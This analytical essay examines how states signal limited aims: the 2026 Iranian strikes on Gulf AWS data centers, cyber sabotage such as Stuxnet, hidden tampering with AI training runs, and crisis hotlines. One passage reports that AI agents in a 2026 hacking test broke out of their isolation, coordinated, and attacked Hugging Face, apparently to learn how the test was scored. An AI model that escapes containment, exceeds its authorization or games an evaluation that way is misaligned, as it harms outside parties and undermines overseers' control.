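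AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more separate data centers with their own power and cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains that a region can lose one zone and keep working. The UAE region lost two of its three zones in March, and the Bahrain region lost one. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that on 24 March Amazon confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks, without saying what they had damaged.

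On 2 April the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) noted that nobody could independently verify either claim. The Amazon claim now looks sound, since the company later confirmed that it lost a second Bahraini zone in April, which took the whole region offline. There is less evidence for the Oracle claim. The Modern War Institute reports damage to the Dubai site, but Oracle did not immediately comment.

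Iran attacked Bahrain's data centers again in July. On 21 July the Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" there. The claim was still unconfirmed when TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared the next day, but later evidence partly supports it. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded attacks on a site at Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another at Zallaq on 24 July, according to ICTbusiness. European satellite images show damage at both sites, though an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, quoted by OODA Loop, said they do not show how extensive it was.

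Amazon's estimate of the damage grew for six months. On 2 March, Amazon expected recovery to take "at least a day". By the end of April, it told customers to expect several months, in notices reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. On 15 September, it said it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported. Most customers had moved their data in time, and the rest lost whatever they had not copied elsewhere. More than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon had restored only five in each place.

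A government judging the attack on its first night would therefore have badly underestimated the harm, and Iran may have done so too. Some of the damage came from firefighters' water, which the attackers could hardly have planned for. A state that wants to do only repairable damage to a data center may not know for months whether it succeeded.

### A reason that came later

Iran's first explanation came through Fars, a news agency close to the government. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes its statement that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Intercept attributes much the same statement to Iranian state television, but says the purpose was to "highlight" that role. The difference may be only in the translation. If it isn't, it matters a good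 deal, because "highlight" would mean Iran was claiming to know what the site was used for, while "identify" would be an admission that it didn't know.

Fars also singled out the site in Bahrain, although the drones' direct hits were in the UAE. That makes the statement look a little like an attempt to find a purpose for whatever the drones had managed to hit.

Later statements gave other reasons and named other targets.

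| Date in 2026 | Iran's stated reason | Targets named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Support for enemy military and intelligence work | Amazon in Bahrain | Kahn |
| 11 March | Being "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" | Dozens of sites, including Microsoft's and Google's | The Intercept |
| 31 March | Providing targeting data for assassinations | 18 companies | bne IntelliNews |
| 2 April | The killing of Iranians | Oracle in Dubai, Amazon in Bahrain | bne IntelliNews |
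| 21 July | An American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant | Amazon in Bahrain | TechSpot |
| 24 July | Supplying information to the American military | Amazon in Bahrain | NDTV |

These reasons imply different stopping points. If Iran was attacking Amazon for hosting military work, Amazon could in principle have made itself safer by moving that work elsewhere, but if Iran was responding to assassinations, only the United States and Israel could remove that reason. The attack of 21 July looks more like Schelling's reply in kind, one expensive site for another, and the exchange could have ended there. But three days later the Guards announced another attack on Amazon and returned to their original accusation.

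The July explanation was also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The Guards described Darkhovin as civilian in a statement quoted by Capacity. If hitting the data center was a fitting response to an attack on a civilian power plant, that suggests the data center was civilian too, but Iran had been saying since March that it was military.

There is no sign that Iran chose to hit Amazon's Bahrain region again in July because the servers there were already offline. Iran presented the strike as the destruction of a vital hub, and it claimed to have attacked American air defenses and radars in Bahrain in the same operation. An American official looking for restraint in the July attacks could still have found some, because the region had been offline for months and the strike interrupted little, much as the missiles at Al Udeid had fallen on a nearly empty base.

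### Banks and soldiers on the same machines

The March outages visibly disrupted three large Emirati banks, two payments firms and Careem, an app for taxis and deliveries. Any effect on the American military was not visible. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware, said the government keeps its more sensitive work in facilities within the United States, though some contractors' data may have been affected. AWS declined to comment on Iran's accusation.

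Iran's suspicion had some basis. The American military uses AWS, and Kahn reports that it runs Anthropic's AI model Claude there for some intelligence functions. Several news organizations said the military had used Claude during the strikes on Iran. But in April the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found no public information on whether these data centers were contributing to military operations. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) treats the attack as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers of this kind.

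Cloud companies also sell the Pentagon dedicated regions. Microsoft runs two, from Iowa and Virginia, and Amazon keeps the locations of its own secret. The data centers most clearly devoted to American military computing were therefore probably out of Iran's reach. The data centers Iran could reach served banks, shops and software firms, and perhaps some military users.

Even if Iran wanted only to interrupt American intelligence work, outside observers would have found that limited aim almost impossible to recognize. The Americans would have had good reason to keep quiet about any disruption to their intelligence work, while people in Dubai could see that their banking apps had stopped working. The public evidence would therefore have looked like an attack on the Gulf's economy whatever Iran intended.

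The law doesn't set a clear boundary either. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that under the dominant legal view, military use of part of a data center can make the whole building a military objective. But an attacker must judge what the building is being used for at that moment, and even the company that runs it may not know. Legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt argue that an attacker must limit a strike to the part of a data center that holds military data if it can.

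In the Emirati case, that kind of precision might have achieved little. Firefighters cut power to the whole building, including its generators, and water damaged equipment the drones had not touched. A drone that hit only the intended row of servers could still have taken every bank hosted in the building offline. Hitting only the outdoor cooling equipment would probably do less lasting harm.

UNIDIR says governments and companies may have to physically separate civilian data centers from military ones as a precaution. Separation would also make attacks easier to interpret, because sparing the civilian buildings would be a limit that both sides could see. But militaries have a strong reason to resist, because an enemy would know exactly where to aim if a building held only military data. Governments have also turned to commercial providers partly because no one else can manage computing on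 the scale they now need.

### The threat of 31 March

Iran's second round of attacks began differently from its first. On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies by name, gave a reason and warned employees to leave their workplaces. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported the hit on Amazon a day later. When the Guards claimed responsibility, they said they would punish the named companies "much more severely" if the assassinations continued, as quoted in Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

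This was a better signal than March's. The threat came before the strike, so nobody had to guess afterwards whether the drones had gone astray. The evacuation warning suggested that Iran wanted to destroy property without killing engineers. The condition also implied an assurance that the attacks would stop if the killings did.

But the companies couldn't meet the condition. They couldn't stop Israeli or American assassinations, and even a firm that canceled all its military contracts overnight couldn't have proved it to the Guards. The threat could work only by leading the companies or their Gulf hosts to pressure Washington, and they had a day or two to do it.

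The list was not a reliable guide to who was in danger. bne IntelliNews prints all 18 names, and Amazon is not among them. Daily Sabah and the Modern War Institute both say that Iran had threatened Amazon as well, so the printed list may be incomplete or Iran may have issued more than one. If the list is right, Iran's first confirmed victim after naming its targets was a company it had not named. (The Modern War Institute also places the list after the attack on Oracle, but reports from that week put the threat first.)

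The list was also oddly mixed, with JP Morgan, Tesla, Boeing and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 alongside Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In early March, a reader of Iranian statements could have thought that Iran objected to one company's military contracts. By April, the obvious link between the targets was American business in the Gulf, and companies not on the list had no reason to think they were safe.

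An attacker also gives up less by giving a warning when the target is a data center. At Ain al-Asad, the Americans could fly their aircraft out of danger. The owner of a data center can send people home and copy the data elsewhere, but the building and its chips will almost certainly still be there when the missiles arrive. Copying helped a great deal in Bahrain, where most customers left between the first loss in March and the second in April. But they left on Amazon's advice, and Iran's threat gave them hardly any additional time.

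The timing of the attacks is the strongest evidence that Iran's aims had some limit. The known strikes on data centers stopped around the April ceasefire and resumed in July, after the truce had collapsed. Iran seems to have treated the data centers as wartime targets, attacking them during the fighting and leaving them alone when it paused. But the Gulf states could have learned this only by waiting, and a general halt in Iranian fire would have produced the same pattern as restraint toward data centers.

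### Countries that were not the main enemy

Neither the UAE nor Bahrain had started the war, and the UAE had refused to let American forces attack Iran from its airspace. Yet Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, far more than it fired at Israel, by the Wall Street Journal's count. Iran's position, according to NDTV, is that it may hit any facility or base in the region that the American military uses for strikes on Iran. Outsiders can't check whether Iran is keeping to this apparent limit when the military's use of a facility consists of a few programs running on a rented machine.

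The data centers also belonged partly to the host countries. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, runs the facility at Askar that holds Amazon's equipment. Iran described its attack as aimed at an American company, but it damaged a Bahraini one, just as the strike on Al Udeid damaged Qatar.

UNIDIR warns that strikes on data centers could draw neutral states into a war. Cloud companies routinely move work between countries, so the computing behind a military campaign may take place in a state that is not involved in the war. A government that wants to cut its enemy off from that computing may feel compelled to attack the neutral state. Each such strike spreads the war, even if the attacker thinks of it as a limited strike on one company's servers. The neutral government will probably care more about the damage on its territory than about the attacker's reasoning.

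Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, point to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, as a possible case, because American and Chinese firms are both building heavily there. They find a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine, and expect that in a regional war Beijing would more likely use diplomatic pressure to keep American companies from accessing their machines there. Malaysia would then not have to work out the aims of a strike.

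Vogt and Kollars also argue that Iran's strikes on Amazon were an "unambiguous threat" of more attacks on digital infrastructure if Iran did not get what it demanded. The threat was clear enough, but the demands were much less clear, and a target can't avoid further attacks by complying if it doesn't know what Iran wants.

### Stargate UAE and the companies' response

According to TechSpot, Iran also threatened in early April to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned AI data center in Abu Dhabi. The $30 billion project has a planned capacity of one gigawatt, and its backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. There are no reports that Iran attacked it. Iran may have spared the site to keep leverage over its owners, who would still have something to lose. It may just as well have preferred targets whose loss people would notice immediately, or expected the Emirates to defend this one well.

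Companies and investors do seem to have understood that the Gulf had become riskier for servers. Doug Madory, who studies internet infrastructure, compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off". The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi complex. The Emirates were considering dispersing the facilities, putting some underground and making them resistant to blasts, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel.

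The strikes did not deter every company. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft was building another in Abu Dhabi. Companies may also have left leases unsigned for reasons unrelated to the drones. Where the strikes did change minds, they did so by making further attacks seem likely, which is nearly the opposite of signaling limited aims. Iran may have gained more from uncertainty about further attacks than it would have from reassuring anyone.

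The Gulf strikes are an imperfect guide to an attack on a frontier AI project. Iran never said that it wanted to slow American AI research, and it had no leading AI project of its own to protect. It hit ordinary cloud facilities, which tend to be much smaller and cheaper than those built for AI, and losing them did not threaten anyone's place in a technological race. Washington also did not have to decide whether the drones were the start of a war, because the war had begun the day before.

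## Can a cyber operation tell its target that it is limited?

A cyber operation is a poor way to show limited aims because the victim may not know for months that anyone has attacked it. By contrast, Amazon told its customers within two days of the first strikes on its Gulf data centers that drones were responsible. Yet many researchers think cyber operations calm crises more often than they inflame them, mainly because they rarely kill anyone. Both views may be right, since a victim can leave an intrusion unanswered without understanding what the attacker wanted.

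### What the victim can see

The damage from a cyber operation is harder for a government to assess than the damage from a missile strike, because investigators have to detect the intrusion, identify the intruder and find everything it touched. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, it is difficult to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to retaliate, and cyber weapons often lose their value once the attacker reveals them, because the victim can repair the weakness they exploit. An attacker therefore has a strong reason not to tell the victim which systems it has entered, even if it wants to show that it left the others alone.

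Denial creates a further problem, because a state that says it never hacked a laboratory can't promise that laboratory it will stop. The two sides can sometimes get around this if the victim knows who was responsible anyway. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) observes that denial often coexists with near certainty about who was responsible, as when Israel kept silent for over a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear site. The victim of a cyber intrusion may be much less sure who was responsible than Syria was.

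Doubt about who launched a cyberattack can restrain the victim. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 participants chose between possible responses to cyberattacks on the United States. In a typical question, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for another. Support for retaliation fell as the government's certainty fell. But this restraint doesn't depend on the attacker's aims, and it could disappear once an intelligence agency became sure who was responsible.

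### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that states will often mistake espionage for preparation for an attack. Breaking into a well-defended network takes time, so a state that wants to be able to disable one in a war has to break in long before. A state that only wants to read its rival's plans also breaks in, and it could later use the same access for an attack. A victim that finds the intruder may break into the intruder's own networks to learn what it intends, which gives the intruder the same reason to fear an attack.

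In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham apply this argument to a crisis between the United States and China. They describe two ways a discovered intrusion could lead to war. The victim might correctly recognize preparations for a cyberattack and use force first. Or it might mistake spying for such preparations and use force against a rival that had no plan to attack. Analysts worry most about intrusions into networks that control nuclear weapons, where even a small chance of an attack could justify a full response.

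However, Buchanan and Cunningham also report that academic studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. States spy on each other constantly, so if they often mistook spying for the start of a war, we would expect more wars. The danger is greater during a crisis, when a government that finds an intruder may think it has only hours to investigate, rather than the month it could take at a calmer time.

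### Stuxnet's invisible limits

Stuxnet, a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet was an unusually limited weapon. It could copy itself onto many computers, but it did physical damage only to equipment arranged like that at Natanz. It was also programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

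Iran's engineers could not see these limits while the program was running. The program showed them normal readings as their machines failed, so they could reasonably have blamed bad parts or careless work. A Belarusian security company found the program in June 2010, and researchers took months to work out its purpose. By late September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The owner of an infected office computer in Indonesia might have thought the attacker was reckless, although the program would not have damaged anything there.

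The attackers couldn't have explained these limits to Iran without ruining the operation, because Iran would have searched for the program and removed it. After researchers published their analysis, Iran could learn what this program was built to do, but not whether there were others. Researchers found two related spying programs, Duqu in 2011 and Flame in 2012.

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. In November 2010 its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacking American banks between 2011 and 2013, and some analysts regard those attacks as a delayed reply. The case supports the view that states tolerate cyber sabotage, but it isn't evidence that Iran recognized the attackers' limits, because the centrifuges had been broken for months before anyone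 could describe those limits.

### A weaker reply than bombing

Lonergan and Lonergan (2022), in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises*, are more hopeful about such operations. Accommodative signaling means responding to a rival while also showing a wish to avoid escalation. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* explains that cyber operations can do this especially well when a state combines them with other signals.

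The Lonergans argue that the weakness of cyber operations is useful. A president who feels he must act can order one that does little lasting harm and kills nobody, and his rival can see that he passed up an airstrike. If the operation is secret, or at least deniable, the rival's public may not demand revenge, and both governments gain time to calm down. The Lonergans accept some exceptions, particularly when an intrusion threatens the command of nuclear weapons.

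But an attacker planning a long air campaign might also begin by disrupting its target's radars and communications. The target would see much the same thing on the first night either way, and could be reassured only if no bombers followed.

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber capabilities have mostly relieved pressure since the end of the Cold War, because they gave leaders nonlethal options that rivals found less threatening. But they warn that in an acute crisis, the same capabilities can speed up the move to war. If so, decades of tolerated hacking are a poor guide to what would happen when both sides already expected to fight.

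### The American operation of June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4A surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to bomb three Iranian sites, then called off the strikes. He wrote on Twitter that a general had told him 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States attacked Iranian computers instead.

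Five days after the shootdown, Valeriano and Jensen wrote in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* (2019) that there had been two covert operations. They thought the United States had tried to disable Iran's missile sites and military command and control. The Washington Post reported that one target was a database Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Attacks on tankers had been a main cause of the crisis, so that target was clearly connected to the offense.

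The public learned of the operation through leaks from unnamed officials, which American newspapers had published by 22 June. Iran's telecommunications minister said two days later that the Americans were trying hard but had not carried out a successful attack. His denial made it easier for Iran not to respond, much as Iran's claim about a few small drones did after Israel's strike near Isfahan in 2024. He would presumably have said the same if the operation had failed.

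Valeriano and Jensen present the episode as a middle option between killing people and backing down completely. That fairly describes what Washington wanted, but there is no good public evidence of how Iran's leaders understood it. Any reassurance they felt could have come from Trump's tweet, in which he openly said he had canceled an airstrike because it would kill too many people, rather than from the cyber operation. The missile sites were also an ambiguous target, like the Pakistani radars that India hit in 2025.

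Iran's later behavior doesn't settle the question either. It did not retaliate militarily for the cyber operation, and the crisis passed without a war. But in July it seized a British tanker, and in September Washington blamed it for an attack on Saudi oil facilities, which Iran denied. The operation may have helped both governments avoid war during the crisis. If it was also meant to warn Iran against further attacks on shipping, the warning had little effect.

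### What the experiments found

Researchers have used surveys and games to test whether people treat cyberattacks differently from bombs. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) compared Americans' reactions to attacks that had similar effects but used different means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even if they thought the damage was comparable. This suggests that the public sees a "firebreak", a gap that keeps a conflict from spreading, between cyberattacks and bombing.

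Jensen and Valeriano ran a larger test, described in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). The polling company YouGov surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised an invented country, Green, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The experiment varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether Green could respond with cyber operations. The table combines responses to all four versions.

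| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Few people in any country wanted to escalate, and cyber incidents didn't noticeably change that. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations offer states a valuable way out of a crisis, but their figures better support the claim that such operations do no harm. When cyber options were available, 688 of roughly 1,500 respondents chose to de-escalate, compared with 680 of roughly 1,500 when they weren't.

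Some groups showed larger differences. Among Americans who wanted a proportionate response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, and 66 did when they had some. Cyber operations may have replaced riskier moves. But respondents with cyber options had a longer list to choose from, which would tend to reduce the number who picked any other option.

Jensen and Valeriano also tried the four versions in live sessions with 400 people, including 213 students, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials. When the crisis hadn't begun with a cyberattack, cyber options raised the share who preferred to de-escalate from 28% to 57%. When the crisis had begun with a cyberattack, which is the case that most resembles sabotage, the share was 41% with cyber options and 44% without, a difference too small to mean much with 100 people in each group.

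### When a cyberattack kills

Cyberattacks may lose some of their calming effect once people die. *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (Kreps and Das, 2017) found that support for airstrikes was dramatically higher when a cyberattack killed Americans than when it did economic damage. Another survey study, quoted in The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), found that support for severe retaliation rose gradually with the severity of the attack, with "no bright line" between a severe attack and a milder one. There may therefore be no clear public threshold for an attacker to stay just below.

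Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a scenario about an attack in Somalia. In every version, the attack killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The experiment varied whether it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. Cadets then chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

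The cadets escalated in 40.7% of the cyberattack cases and only 5.0% of the armed ones. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers defined escalation, so it is weaker evidence against using cyber operations to calm a crisis than it first appears. Cadets responding to cyberattacks had more ways to escalate, because the researchers counted bombing in response to a cyberattack as escalation but bombing in response to a bombing as proportionate if the target was of the same kind.

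Sukin and Hedgecock recognize this and compare the cadets' choices with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, the cadets escalated 54% of the time, compared with 43% expected from random choice. After an armed attack by the same group, they escalated 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. The scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern.

A cyberattack made cadets about eight percentage points less likely to choose a physical attack on a state, after adjustment for their background and opinions. But about a third of those facing a cyberattack still chose some kind of physical response. A firebreak between cyber and physical conflict seems to exist, but an attacker who had killed twelve people couldn't safely rely on it.

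### What surveys and games leave out

These experiments remove most of the problem described at the start of this section. Participants are told what happened, how much damage it did and, in most cases, who was responsible. They don't have to wonder whether the attack is still going on. A cabinet would have to decide without knowing any of this for certain, and its members would face the consequences of their decision.

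Members of the public aren't substitutes for leaders either, because they don't receive secret intelligence or advice from generals who want to strike first. A leader can still learn from them what response voters might accept. Cadets know more about military force but are years away from making such decisions. Most of these studies also stop after one response, so they can't show how a second or third exchange would go.

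An Institute for Defense Analyses paper similarly calls the claim that cyber operations help states leave a crisis an extrapolation, because the research wasn't designed to test whether such operations have a calming effect during a military crisis. Michael Fischerkeller adds in Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) that there is no experience of such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers; the United States and Iran were very unequal in 2019.

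*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study cyber threats to nuclear forces. Fear of being vulnerable gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their own cyber weapons was more dangerous, because it encouraged them to attack the other side's nuclear forces. This suggests that uncertainty does not automatically lead to restraint, since an attacker may be much less uncertain than its victim.

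### When a training run fails

An AI developer may find sabotage even harder to recognize than Iran's engineers did. The engineers could at least see that their centrifuges were broken, whereas a training run can produce poor results even when nobody interferes.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has tampered with a particular run. Sabotaged runs fail 80% of the time and ordinary ones 20%. If the run fails, the chance that it was sabotaged rises to about 17%. The failure was probably innocent, but the developer's suspicion of its rival has more than tripled, and it would have risen just as much if the rival had done nothing.

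A victim that mistakes sabotage for bad luck receives no warning and starts again. This is a serious difficulty for Hendrycks and Khoja's idea that mild sabotage, from the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, can warn the victim. The attacker could make the sabotage obvious enough to notice, but it would then give up the secrecy that was supposed to keep the dispute quiet.

Once the developer finds malicious code, it has to ask what it has missed. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that it initially estimates a 30% chance that the attacker is expansive. Suppose also that a limited attacker would hide one piece of malicious code in the developer's systems, and an expansive one would hide five. The developer searches and finds exactly one.

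| Chance that the search finds any given piece | Estimated chance of an expansive attacker after finding exactly one |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 12% |
| 10% | About 58% |

A developer that searches thoroughly and finds one piece can conclude that there was probably only one, because it would have found more if there had been five. A developer that searches poorly would conclude that there were probably more, since it would have been lucky to find the piece if there had been only one. Under the earlier 20% threshold, the first developer would hold back and the second would respond in full. The attacker did the same thing in both cases, and it probably doesn't know how well its victim searches.

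The attacker could help reassure the victim by disclosing where the code is. This would be some evidence of limited aims, because the attacker would lose its access and perhaps a method it had hoped to use again. The victim could also check that the code is where the attacker said it was. But an attacker with broader aims and five pieces of code in place could reveal one and keep the rest, so the disclosure would reassure only a victim that was already fairly confident in its own search.

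The damage may also be larger than the attacker planned. Jacquelyn Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that how far an intrusion could reach depends on how the network is built, including how centralized it is and how entangled it is with civilian systems. She is writing about nuclear forces, but the point also applies to a company that trains its models on machines it uses for commercial services. And a developer that finds evidence of tampering may no longer trust months of results, including those the attacker never touched, so sabotage meant to delay it by two weeks could delay it by half a year.

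### Intrusions that no government ordered

This section has so far assumed that the intruder is a state that wanted something. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* considers cases in which the victim is wrong about who intruded or why. Malware might spread by accident from ordinary systems to nuclear ones, or a state might blame its rival for a third party's operation. In 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, added another possibility.

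In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked. AI agents also entered an Australian Medicare portal without authorization that year.

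The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so for about a week it could not have given Hugging Face an honest explanation. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, it would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from a leading American AI company. It would have considered many other explanations before the true one, that the intruders were looking for information about how a test was scored.

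The American government could have truthfully said that it had ordered no attack. But a government that had ordered one would say the same, and might blame a runaway agent. Each real accident makes that excuse more believable, so a victim may become slower both to retaliate and to recognize a deliberate attack. A direct link between the two governments might help them exchange evidence, if the one denying the attack had any.

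Agents could also weaken a sincere promise of limited aims. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a test, but they attacked an outside company. Suppose a state tells its agents to disrupt one data center and leave everything else alone. If they strayed in the same way, the victim would find intruders in systems the state had promised to spare, and the state might learn of it only when the victim replied.

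## Do hotlines and go-betweens help in time?

A state whose agents accidentally entered the wrong systems would want to explain the mistake before the victim responded. Hotlines, which are standing direct links between governments or militaries, are meant for this. They have helped when both sides wanted to avoid the same accident and someone with authority answered. They have worked less well between the United States and China, largely because Beijing has sometimes chosen not to answer. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries announced in September 2026 may have the same weakness.

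A government may need to warn of a strike, explain events as they happen, or agree to stop. A hotline that works for one of these purposes may be useless for another. For example, a colonel who answers it can pass on a warning but usually can't agree to end a war.

### Warning before a strike

On 4 April 2017 a nerve agent killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Washington blamed Syria's government and decided to strike Shayrat, the air base it said the attack had come from. The base also housed Russian troops. Since 2015 the American and Russian militaries had kept a telephone line to prevent clashes between their aircraft over Syria, and American officers used it to warn the Russians before the strike. American ships then fired 59 cruise missiles at the base. Moscow reported no Russian deaths.

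The warning had to identify the base, or the Russians would not have known to leave. But Russia could pass the warning on to Syria, which could then move its own people and aircraft. Washington accepted a less damaging strike because it cared more about avoiding a fight with Russia, and that made its restraint toward Russia easier to believe. Moscow still condemned the attack and said it was suspending the hotline agreement, though the two militaries returned to the agreement within weeks. An attacker that plans to use the same hotline to explain itself the next day therefore can't be sure the other side will answer.

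### Explaining a movement

The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in 1963 as a teletype link, which gave both governments a written text to translate carefully. They first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, later recalled that he learned the line ended at the Pentagon and had to have it connected to the White House.

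On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. The carrier Saratoga sent aircraft toward the ship. Soviet vessels were watching the American fleet, and Egypt had already accused the United States of fighting on Israel's side. To prevent a misunderstanding, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to pass this on to the others involved. Kosygin told Egypt's president.

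Two days later Kosygin threatened action, "including military", if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. He also sent the Sixth Fleet toward Syria but didn't mention this on the hotline, because he knew the Soviet vessels would report the change of course. He evidently expected Moscow to take the movement more seriously than a message about it. The fighting in Syria stopped that day, though Israel had also taken the ground it wanted.

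### Agreeing to stop

Washington and Moscow built the hotline because they had struggled to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. When he agreed on 28 October to withdraw his missiles, he had the message read on Radio Moscow to save time.

The broadcast left out part of the deal. The evening before, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept the promise secret. He later refused to accept a letter that put the promise in writing. Speed mattered that weekend, but so did having a messenger whose words the White House could deny. Indian and Pakistani officers did not need such secrecy for their hotline call of May 2025, which stopped the firing but did not settle the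 dispute.

### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base with 24 people on board. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, telephoned Chinese officials for hours without an answer. China held the crew for 11 days.

On 4 February 2023, an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. China's defense ministry later said that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

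China has several reasons to distrust such calls. It objects to American surveillance flights and warships near its coast, and it suspects that a dependable hotline would make them safer and therefore more common. Chinese officials are often said to have compared this to the United States wanting a seat belt so that it can drive faster. Refusing a call is also an easy way for Beijing to express anger. And Chinese officers generally can't speak for their government until the Communist Party's leaders settle on a position, which may take longest when the facts are unclear.

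Better hotline equipment would solve none of these problems. A line to someone closer to China's leaders might help with the last one, but it wouldn't persuade a government to answer if it sees an advantage in silence.

China has taken some American calls at tense moments. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021), Milley added that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol gave China new reasons to worry. Li could not hold Milley to the promise, and no public evidence shows whether Li believed it.

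### When a go-between is better

A go-between is usually slower than a direct line because every message passes through another office. But two governments that have sworn never to talk to each other can use one and deny that they are talking. The Swiss carried messages between Washington and Tehran in 2020 while leaders on both sides insulted each other in public.

A go-between can also vouch for a message. If its diplomats have just met the sender's leaders, they can say how serious those leaders seemed. A sender that lies through a go-between may also lose its help later. Iran had a reason not to deceive Qatar in June 2025, for example, because it needed Qatar's help to arrange a ceasefire.

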